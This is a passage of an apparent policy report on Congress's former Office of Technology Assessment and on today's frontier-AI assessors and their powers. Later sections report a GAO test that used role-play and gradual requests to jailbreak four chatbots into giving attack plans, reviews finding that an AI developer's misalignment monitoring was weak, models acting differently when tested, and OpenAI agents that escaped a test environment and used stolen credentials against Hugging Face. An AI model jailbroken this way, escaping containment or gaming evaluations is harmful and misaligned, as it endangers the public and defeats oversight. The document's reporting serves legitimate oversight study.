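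Congress then passed a law requiring a third study. OTA delivered the classified version in August 1987. Its legal right to obtain information from the Defense Department did not include a right to publish it, and the two took until the end of March 1988 to settle most of their dispute over what could be made public. The public version, the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), appeared in May without the last three chapters, which covered ways an enemy might defeat the system. OTA protested in the report that adversaries would have learned nothing new from those chapters.

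The third study was the most damaging to the programme. Its conclusions became public before its official release, and the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported OTA's view that the system's software would probably cause it to "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone used it in a real attack. Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* reports that Congress had cut the request for fiscal year 1987 from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, and that year was nearly over when OTA delivered its classified report. The 1985 assessment may have contributed to the cut, but other scientists were also raising doubts. Shuger's admiring article, *How to revolutionize Washington with 140 people*, therefore gives OTA too much credit when it suggests that the office might already have stopped the whole programme.

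### How valuable was OTA's work?

OTA produced about 750 publications, a figure often cited to show how productive it was. Only a few hundred were book-length assessments, and the others included memoranda, background papers and workshop proceedings. The figure also doesn't measure whether anyone used them. In 1979 Jim Sasser, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded OTA, said colleagues complained of studies gathering dust in a warehouse.

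OTA's work on polygraphs is a better example of its influence. In 1983 it reviewed the research and found no scientific support for using them to screen employees for security. In 1988 Congress passed a law that strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs, and The New Atlantis gives OTA's findings much of the credit.

OTA may have done some of its most useful work after finishing a report. Blair recalls that while Congress was debating the Clean Air Act, staff from both parties asked OTA's analysts to model how particular provisions would affect particular states. Senator Stevens called the analysts "shared staff". CBO helps committees informally in much the same way.

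In surveys, most congressional staff said they found OTA's reports useful, but it is less clear how many read them. OTA wrote one-page summaries for members of Congress, and one representative asked whether these could be double-spaced. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) reports a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior congressional staff said that access to good nonpartisan expertise was very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. These answers are evidence of demand for expertise in general, but they don't show that OTA used to meet it.

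One saving credited to OTA came from a 1994 study of the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers. OTA judged the upgrade sound but found that the agency had not thought enough about how the computers would improve its services. The New Atlantis reports that Congress used OTA's options to save several hundred million dollars. OTA's budget peaked at $21.3 million a year, so even $200 million would have paid for the office for nine years. But The New Atlantis does not explain how the saving was calculated, and GAO, Congress's auditor, had already found problems with the plan. OTA plausibly paid for itself, but the evidence is a handful of anecdotes, several from people who worked there.

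### Four explanations for the closure

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994, for the first time in four decades. They had promised to cut Congress's own spending.

One explanation is that Republicans wanted a symbolic cut. OTA accounted for about 1 percent of Congress's budget, so closing it saved little, but it let Republicans say they had abolished an entire agency. GAO took a far larger cut, losing 39 percent of its staff between 1992 and 1998, but survived. Closing OTA does not seem to have worked very well as a symbol. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, quoted in The New Atlantis, found that the press portrayed the closure as either short-sighted or the end of a perk, like free ice deliveries. The wish for a symbol explains why Republicans wanted to abolish an agency, but not why they chose OTA, since CBO was also small and abolishing it would have made the same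 point.

**OTA had a reputation for partisanship.** Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, said that liberal Democrats made up most of OTA's staff and that its advice was often bad. The New Atlantis reports that many leading Republicans privately agreed and were still bitter about the missile defence studies. Blair, who was there at the time, doubts that these studies were the main reason for the closure. In public, at least, Republicans gave other reasons. Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, said that OTA had "done a good job" but that other agencies duplicated its work.

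CBO had also angered Republicans, but in 1995 its conservative critics called for new staff, whereas Congress closed OTA. A reputation for bias therefore cannot fully explain why the two offices were treated differently.

OTA worked slowly, and a typical assessment took 18 to 24 months. Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said that OTA had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". Julie Gorte, a former OTA analyst, replied that it worked on "termites in the basement" problems, which could wait, rather than on emergencies. This is a fair answer for subjects that Congress returns to every few years, but the long turnaround meant that OTA had to guess what Congress would be deciding two years later. In the late 1970s Peterson tried to plan ahead by drawing up a list of priorities, with advice from more than 5,000 people outside OTA. The committee chairs on the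 board resisted because they wanted the staff for their own requests.

CBO rarely has to guess what to work on, because the bills that committees approve largely set its agenda. People complain that CBO is slow too, but they complain because they have to wait for work they need.

OTA had few defenders in the new Congress. About a third of the members were new, according to Blair, and most of these had never dealt with OTA. Only committee chairs, the board or the director could start an assessment. That rule had reassured committees in 1972, but it left OTA with few supporters once the chairs changed. The House did not appoint its members of the governing board in 1995. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed a compromise that would have cut OTA's budget to $15 million and moved it into the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff at the Library of Congress. The Senate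 Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm the Research Service. The attempt failed, and OTA closed on September 29, 1995.

This explanation is the most convincing of the four, but it is incomplete, because CBO also works mainly for committees. Committees could do their work without OTA, but Congress's own rules require CBO's estimates, so members need those figures even if they have never spoken to a CBO analyst. The same Congress that closed OTA relied on a CBO score for its 1996 welfare bill.

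No comparable rule protects the Congressional Research Service, yet it survived too. Any member can ask it a question, and by the mid-2000s it was answering about half a million a year. An advisory body can apparently be safe either because the rules require its work or because nearly every member uses it, and neither was true of OTA.

### Why neutrality did not save it

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bimber argues that OTA was cautious because of whom it served. An expert who advises a president serves one person and may benefit from supporting that person's policies. OTA had to satisfy two parties, two chambers and many committees, and control of Congress could change at the next election. Taking sides would have pleased some of them and made enemies of the others. Neutrality was therefore a survival strategy, and Bimber's theory predicts that other experts who serve a divided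 legislature will adopt it too.

OTA's history fits this account. When a few senators could place their aides on its staff, critics in both parties distrusted it. It grew more careful as it came to depend on the goodwill of the whole board. But a report that sets out options for everyone rarely helps anyone win a vote. One leading congressman complained to the New York Times that Congress needed clear advice instead of a list of options. By 1995 many members respected OTA, but few had a strong reason to fight for it.

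CBO serves the same divided Congress and also refuses to make recommendations, so neutrality did not cause OTA's closure either. In a passage that Cato Unbound quotes, Bimber attributes the closure to OTA's part in the policy process being less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of the other agencies. In other words, both parties found OTA acceptable because it was neutral, but it lacked the formal role that made CBO necessary to them.

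With only one closure to study, nobody can prove that a formal role would have saved OTA. Such a role would also have been difficult to define. CBO can estimate the cost of almost any bill, even if that cost is zero, but it is much less obvious which bills need a technology assessment.

### Who does the work now?

When Congress closed OTA, the House Appropriations Committee said that other agencies could take over any functions worth keeping. GAO has come closest to doing so. In 2002, with up to $500,000 for a pilot project, it assessed the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border and consulted 35 outside experts. GAO had published 16 assessments by April 2020, or about one a year, whereas OTA completed 15 to 20 a year in the 1980s.

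In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO gave technology assessment to a new science and technology team, which also audits federal research programmes. GAO planned to expand the team from 49 staff to as many as 140. Congress has given its instructions in reports accompanying spending bills, and as of 2020 had never given GAO specific statutory authority for technology assessment. Washington Monthly points out that the team's growth depends on earning legislators' trust. Blair thinks GAO is very good at auditing a science programme but has not reproduced the strengths of an OTA assessment, such as peer review and access to outside advisers.

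The Congressional Research Service handles quick questions. It mostly summarises existing research, which is less useful when little research exists. One employee who had also worked at OTA told The New Atlantis that anything taking two weeks used to count as a major project at the Research Service.

The National Academies, private bodies chartered by Congress, produce authoritative studies, but their panels usually have to agree on a recommendation. The Academies have often been slower than OTA, and the money for a study Congress wants usually passes through an executive agency, which may oppose the study.

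Congress's own staff cannot easily fill the gap. The number of committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee employs many people with doctorates, but acknowledged at a hearing that committee staff "are not a replacement for OTA".

Congress mainly lacks a permanent office that brings opposing experts together, spends a year or more on a subject, and then stays available to both parties while they write the law. A 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration also found that no agency was clearly responsible for scanning for future issues. The Academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service and creating a small office under a congressional science adviser. It did not consider reviving OTA, because Congress had declined to do so for more than two decades.

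The 1972 act is still in force, so Congress could reopen OTA just by funding it and appointing a board. The House voted to provide $6 million for 2020, but the final law left the money out. Supporters introduced another revival bill in 2026.

Germany's parliament has kept a technology office since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under fixed-term contracts, and the parties in parliament choose its topics together. Because the analysts work for the institute, a new majority has no parliamentary staff to abolish, although it could let the contract lapse. The office has lasted without a role in passing laws like the CBO's, so such a role is evidently not essential everywhere. It can also work quickly, as its early study of generative AI showed.

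## Which bodies already assess frontier AI, and what powers do they have?

Since 2023, governments have set up several bodies to assess frontier AI. Some test models, and others review published research. None of them works for a legislature, and most have no legal power over the companies whose models they study.

### Six levels of authority

An official assessor may have no special powers at all, or it may be able to take a model off the market. There are roughly six levels:

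1. Summarise published evidence. The body reads research and company reports that anyone could read.
2. Request access. It asks a company to let it test a model, perhaps before release, and the company can refuse.
3. Compel information. The law obliges whoever holds the information to hand it over.
4. Issue a formal warning. The body sends a finding to an authority with legal powers, under a procedure that the law sets out.
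5. License. A company needs the body's permission before it can release a model.
6. Stop. The body can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

CBO is at the third level, but only for data that federal agencies hold. The scale measures legal power, not influence. Congress could write a procedural trigger, like the one that requires CBO's estimates, for a body at any level.

A body can also have one power without the ones below it. The EU's scientific panel, for example, can issue formal warnings but cannot itself force a company to give it information.

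The two highest levels belong to government departments, not to the bodies that advise them. China requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with its internet regulator. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democratic senators later complained of a "black-box" process, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

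| Body | Highest level | Creator | Who appoints its head or members | Yearly budget | Main output | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO (for reference) | Compel information, from federal agencies | Congress, 1974 | Leaders of the House and Senate | About $70 million | Cost estimates and budget projections | Outside the executive, but either chamber can remove the director |
| GAO | Compel information, mainly from federal agencies | Congress, 1921 | The president, with the Senate's consent | About $800 million for all its work | Audits, including a covert test of chatbots | Outside the executive, with a 15-year term for its head |
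| CAISI, the US testing centre | Request access | The Biden administration, 2023 | The administration | $10 million, plus a loan | Model evaluations, few of them public since June 2026 | No legal protection |
| UK AI Security Institute | Request access | The UK government, 2023 | The government | Roughly $80–90 million | Model evaluations, many of them public | No legal protection |
| EU scientific panel | Issue a formal warning | The EU AI Act, 2024 | The European Commission | Part of the Commission's budget | Alerts and advice to the EU's AI Office | Members must be independent of AI developers |
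| International AI Safety Report | Summarise published evidence | Governments at a 2023 summit | Its chair leads the writers, and governments nominate advisers | UK government support | A yearly report | The writers control the text |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Summarise published evidence | The UN General Assembly, 2025 | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | UN support | A yearly summary report | Members serve as individuals |

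### The American testing centre

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 under an executive order, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement. Congress never passed a law creating it, so a commerce secretary can rename or redirect it with an announcement.

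In June 2025, U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists its new tasks, which include focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, comparing American models with foreign ones, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology by other countries. The last task fits badly with the others, because critics have reason to doubt a testing body's findings, even when its tests are sound, if it also speaks for the industry it tests.

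By October 2026, NIST's center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's page for the center lists almost the same duties as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because a model might otherwise refuse to attack a test network and the testers would not find out whether it could.

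CAISI has a small budget for this work. It received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. That is roughly a fifth of CBO's budget.

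In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He was out within days, and accounts of his departure differ. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, which people attributed partly to the White House's hostility towards Anthropic. The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. But *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still being processed as a new employee when the department picked someone else.

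Whichever version is right, the administration did not have to give a reason or follow any procedure, whereas removing a CBO director requires a vote. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. NIST's director then took over as acting head.

### The halt in publication

In early June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. One of them, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, wanted security to play a bigger part in evaluations. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, which Hindustan Times also published as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Journal reported that the White House had already made CAISI take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI.

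It is reasonable to withhold a detailed account of how a model broke into a network, because it could help attackers, but that is a weaker reason to withhold the overall results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In his letter, Budd (2026) pointed out that CAISI had warned businesses in its reports about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

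The halt was not total. NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the Journal's story. One case is not enough to show that CAISI may publish only on foreign models, but if that is the policy, the public will learn much less about the weaknesses of American systems than about those of Chinese ones.

CAISI also seems to have had little influence inside the government. It had apparently tested Anthropic's new model days before the June restrictions, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. Yet Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. None of them was legally required to consider CAISI's findings, just as Congress was not legally required to consider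 OTA's.

The executive order Trump signed on June 2 gave the security agencies a larger role. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency are to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developers of those models for access up to 30 days before the models go to selected partners, but the developers can decline.

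The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

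### Should the testers work closely with the White House?

In October 2026 the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former officials said CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

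The best argument for this arrangement is how little influence CAISI had in June. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. Supporters also told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps funding. Kratsios has told Congress that CAISI could use more resources, so it would have at least one ally there.

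Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. This fear has some basis, because White House officials had reportedly already forced out a director, removed an announcement and stopped publication. They did so while CAISI formally answered to the Commerce Department, so keeping CAISI in that department would not be enough to make it independent.

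CAISI could have access to the White House without being under its control, much as CBO works with committees that do not edit its estimates. It would need the right to present its findings to the president's advisers, but those advisers would not need to manage its staff. An informal reporting line makes it hard for outsiders to know who can change a finding.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

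Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in June 2026. He had argued in January that it was unhealthy for every administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0. The bill would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and keep the initials CAISI.

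The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give CAISI's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. The director would get the main benefit of being close to the White House without having to report to either office.

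The bill does much less for independence. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no list of grounds for dismissal, so the administration could have removed Burns just as easily under this law. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, and a director with so little job security is unlikely to publish over the White House's objections.

Companies could also still refuse to take part, and CAISI would need their consent to publish information they had supplied. No level of government could use that information to regulate the supplying company's related activities. These protections may persuade companies to share more, but they also limit what anyone can do with a worrying result.

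Transformer argues that a statute would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to abolish and might help it attract staff. That seems right, but the protection would last only five years, when the new law would expire. The law would also leave the administration free to ignore CAISI's findings.

The bill authorises $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to provide through spending bills. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that limited the bill to $20 million. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

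### What Congress's auditor found without special access

In November 2026 GAO published the results of a test that needed no company's permission. Its investigators asked the consumer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini for attack plans, randomly assigning two chatbots to a bombing and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused at first. The investigators then tried known ways around the safeguards, such as role-playing and moving towards the request in small, innocent-looking steps. Each chatbot produced an attack plan in under 12 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*.

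Senator Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who had requested the test, promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release. She will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in the new Congress, so she can hold the hearing.

The test shows that determined users could get past the safeguards, but not how often they would succeed. GAO did not say which chatbot produced which plan, so customers cannot compare the companies. It tested models from the spring, and companies had released stronger ones by November. CAISI can examine a model before release and with its safeguards off, so it could answer questions that GAO cannot, but GAO was free to publish what it found.

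### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has much the same legal powers as CAISI. It is part of the government's science and technology department and relies on companies to let it test models before launch. Like CAISI, it used to have "safety" in its name.

The British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget according to the Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer, which also reports that it has more than three times the staff. The ratios differ because Transformer counts the loan as part of CAISI's funding. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

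On December 1, 2026, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyberattack test, which simulates the computer network of a company with valuable research. The test had taken five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The simulated network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company. But the institute thinks the models can probably do more than it reported. The institute will need a harder test, because models solved this one the first time it was used.

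The institute's clearest effect has been on the companies. Developers usually publish a "system card" describing how they tested a new model. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. Developers can fix flaws they know about, so the testing plausibly made these models safer. But companies choose what to put in the cards, and CAISI may have found problems that they left out.

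The British institute is also close to the head of government, as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute has still published, which suggests that CAISI's silence is the administration's choice, not an inevitable result of working with the White House. But the December finding suited Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had said the day before that AI had reached a "tipping point". A finding that embarrassed the government would better test the institute's independence.

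### The European panel that can raise an alarm

The EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission planned a panel of 60 experts serving renewable two-year terms.

Under Article 90 of the act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", a category that brings extra duties for the developer. The act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, but the Commission can also designate a model that took fewer.

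The panel must state the facts and its reasons in the alert. The Commission then informs a board of national representatives and may demand documents, evaluate the model, and ask the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. If the company does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company on its behalf.

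This gives the panel a legal route from a scientific finding to an authority that can act on it, which CAISI lacks. The panel can also raise a concern without waiting for an official to ask. However, the Commission does not have to act on an alert. It also chooses the panel's members, so the experts depend on the institution they are supposed to warn.

The act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether alerts change decisions. The act also does not require anyone to publish an alert, so outsiders may not hear about the first one.

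### Two international panels and the climate model

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers who commented on the first edition, but the writers decided what to say.

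The first edition described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they wait for firm evidence of a risk, they may be unprepared for it, but if they act early, their measures may prove unnecessary. The report gave governments a common account of the science, but it did not produce agreement on policy. Less than two weeks after it came out, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

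The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The secretary-general proposed the members, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel must produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The assembly wanted the first summary in time for a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The panel is too new to have a record of influencing decisions, and it starts without the support of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

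People often compare these bodies to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which also reviews published research and makes no policy recommendations. The main difference is who controls the final text. IPCC scientists write long reports and a short Summary for Policymakers. Delegates from the 195 member governments must then agree on every sentence of the summary. The scientists attend and can reject a change that contradicts the full report, which governments accept as a whole.

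Governments find it harder to dismiss a summary they have approved themselves, but they can use the approval process to remove things they dislike. In 2014 they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from one summary, although the material stayed in the full report. Approval also doesn't guarantee support. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a UN climate conference from formally "welcoming" the report.

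Neither AI body has to negotiate its text this way, so the writers can say things that some governments dislike, but those governments can more easily disown the conclusions. The UN panel falls somewhere in between, because governments vote on its members.

The pace of AI would also make line-by-line approval difficult. The IPCC's major assessments take five to seven years, and even a yearly report has proved too slow for Bengio's team, which published two shorter updates between editions, in October and November 2025.

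## How could an AI advisory body get the information and staff it needs?

CBO takes much of its data from published statistics. The 1974 budget act also obliges executive agencies to give CBO's director any available material the director considers necessary, unless disclosing it would break the law. Agencies sometimes ignore this obligation.

### When an agency refuses

Golden Dome is President Trump's planned missile shield for the whole United States. In May 2026 CBO estimated that a system matching his executive order would cost about $1.2 trillion over two decades, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). The Pentagon's figure was $185 billion. CBO did not know what the Pentagon meant to build, and said that system's long-term cost was impossible to estimate.

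In August David Mosher, who leads CBO's work on national security, said the Golden Dome office had turned down repeated requests for a briefing. "I know nothing about what they're actually building," he said, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the office, meanwhile complained that CBO had estimated the cost of the wrong system. According to Defense One (2026), CBO had explained in its report that it chose the components from the wording of the executive order because the Pentagon had provided no details.

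Mosher thought a briefing would probably not have changed the estimate, because CBO's task was to cost what the order called for, not what the Pentagon planned. But Congress has to decide whether to pay for the Pentagon's plans, and CBO could say only that the Pentagon must be planning a smaller system, expecting other accounts to cover part of the cost, or both. The programme's leaders have said they publish little because the threat from foreign spies is so high. That threat is a reason to brief CBO in private, and some of its analysts have security clearances.

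The budget act sets no penalty for a refusal, and CBO cannot sue or issue a subpoena. It can publish an estimate based on what it knows, explain what is missing, and hope Congress takes up the matter. Members of both parties were already angry that the Pentagon had left questions about Golden Dome unanswered. They also have some leverage, because the administration wants $17.5 billion for the programme in fiscal year 2027.

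GAO can go further and sue an agency that withholds records. The comptroller general first sends the agency's head a written demand, which gives the agency 20 days to respond. If it still refuses, the comptroller general can report this to Congress and the president, and can sue after another 20 days. But the president or the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can block the lawsuit by certifying that the records fall under certain legal exemptions, such as the one for internal deliberations, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's work. OMB is one of the agencies that senators accuse of refusing to cooperate with GAO audits, so its director could block a lawsuit against his own office.

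GAO's best-known attempt to use its power to sue for information failed. In 2002 David Walker, then comptroller general, sued Vice President Dick Cheney to find out whom his energy task force had met. A federal judge dismissed the case, partly because Congress had neither issued a subpoena nor expressed support for the lawsuit, and Walker did not appeal. Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to sue in 2017. The power is probably most useful as a threat, and only if agencies believe the comptroller general would sue.

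### What only the companies know

Private companies hold the most important facts about frontier AI, including how their unreleased models behave, what happened during training, and what went wrong when their employees used the models. CBO has a right to information only from federal agencies, while GAO's right extends to some contractors and recipients of federal money. An AI office could test public models without permission, as GAO did with four chatbots, but a company's strongest model may not be public.

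Staff at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, have probably seen more inside AI companies than any other outsiders. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, often for hours. METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models.

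Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's reviewers read the internal version, which contained material Anthropic left out of the public one. They based their review on that document alone, so they had to rely on Anthropic's account of its own evidence.

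Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

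The material missing from the public version included examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, although a reviewer who needs a company's permission to publish cannot count on always getting it.

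Even complete access to a company's test results would leave some doubt, because models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### Publishing without losing access

METR had much better access for its next study, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

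Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms allowed METR to tell readers this, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

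ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the very risks METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic did not redact a conclusion that was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. But a company could give the same reason for hiding evidence that merely embarrassed it, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

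METR published a second review the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. This time METR was able to describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

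In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that confidential reviews are enough. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants can check a company's books in private because they already agree on the rules, but AI researchers are still working out theirs, so they need to see the evidence and argue about it.

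CBO handled a milder form of this problem by signing nondisclosure agreements with drug companies. It could use what it learned without publishing any company's plans, and anyone could later compare its estimate for the Medicare drug benefit with actual spending.

Another solution is to publish totals and keep each firm's answers secret, as statistical agencies do. American law makes it a crime for these agencies' employees to reveal those answers. Publishing totals works well when thousands of firms reply to a survey, but with only four or five frontier developers, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn a good deal about its rivals.

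An AI office would probably need two versions of its more sensitive findings. The public version would give the conclusion and the method, and describe what had been left out. A few members of Congress from both parties, and their cleared staff, would see the full evidence, much as the intelligence committees see classified material. The opposition could then check that the office was not shielding a company or the government. The office would also need a legal right to publish its conclusions, which OTA lacked in its dispute with the Pentagon over missile defence.

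### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also depend on employees, who know which records exist and what they mean. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine its records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

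Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The AI blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI did not say publicly what else they had done.

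The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but that the manager gave no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, and he denied doing so.

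In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, three fired employees said their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

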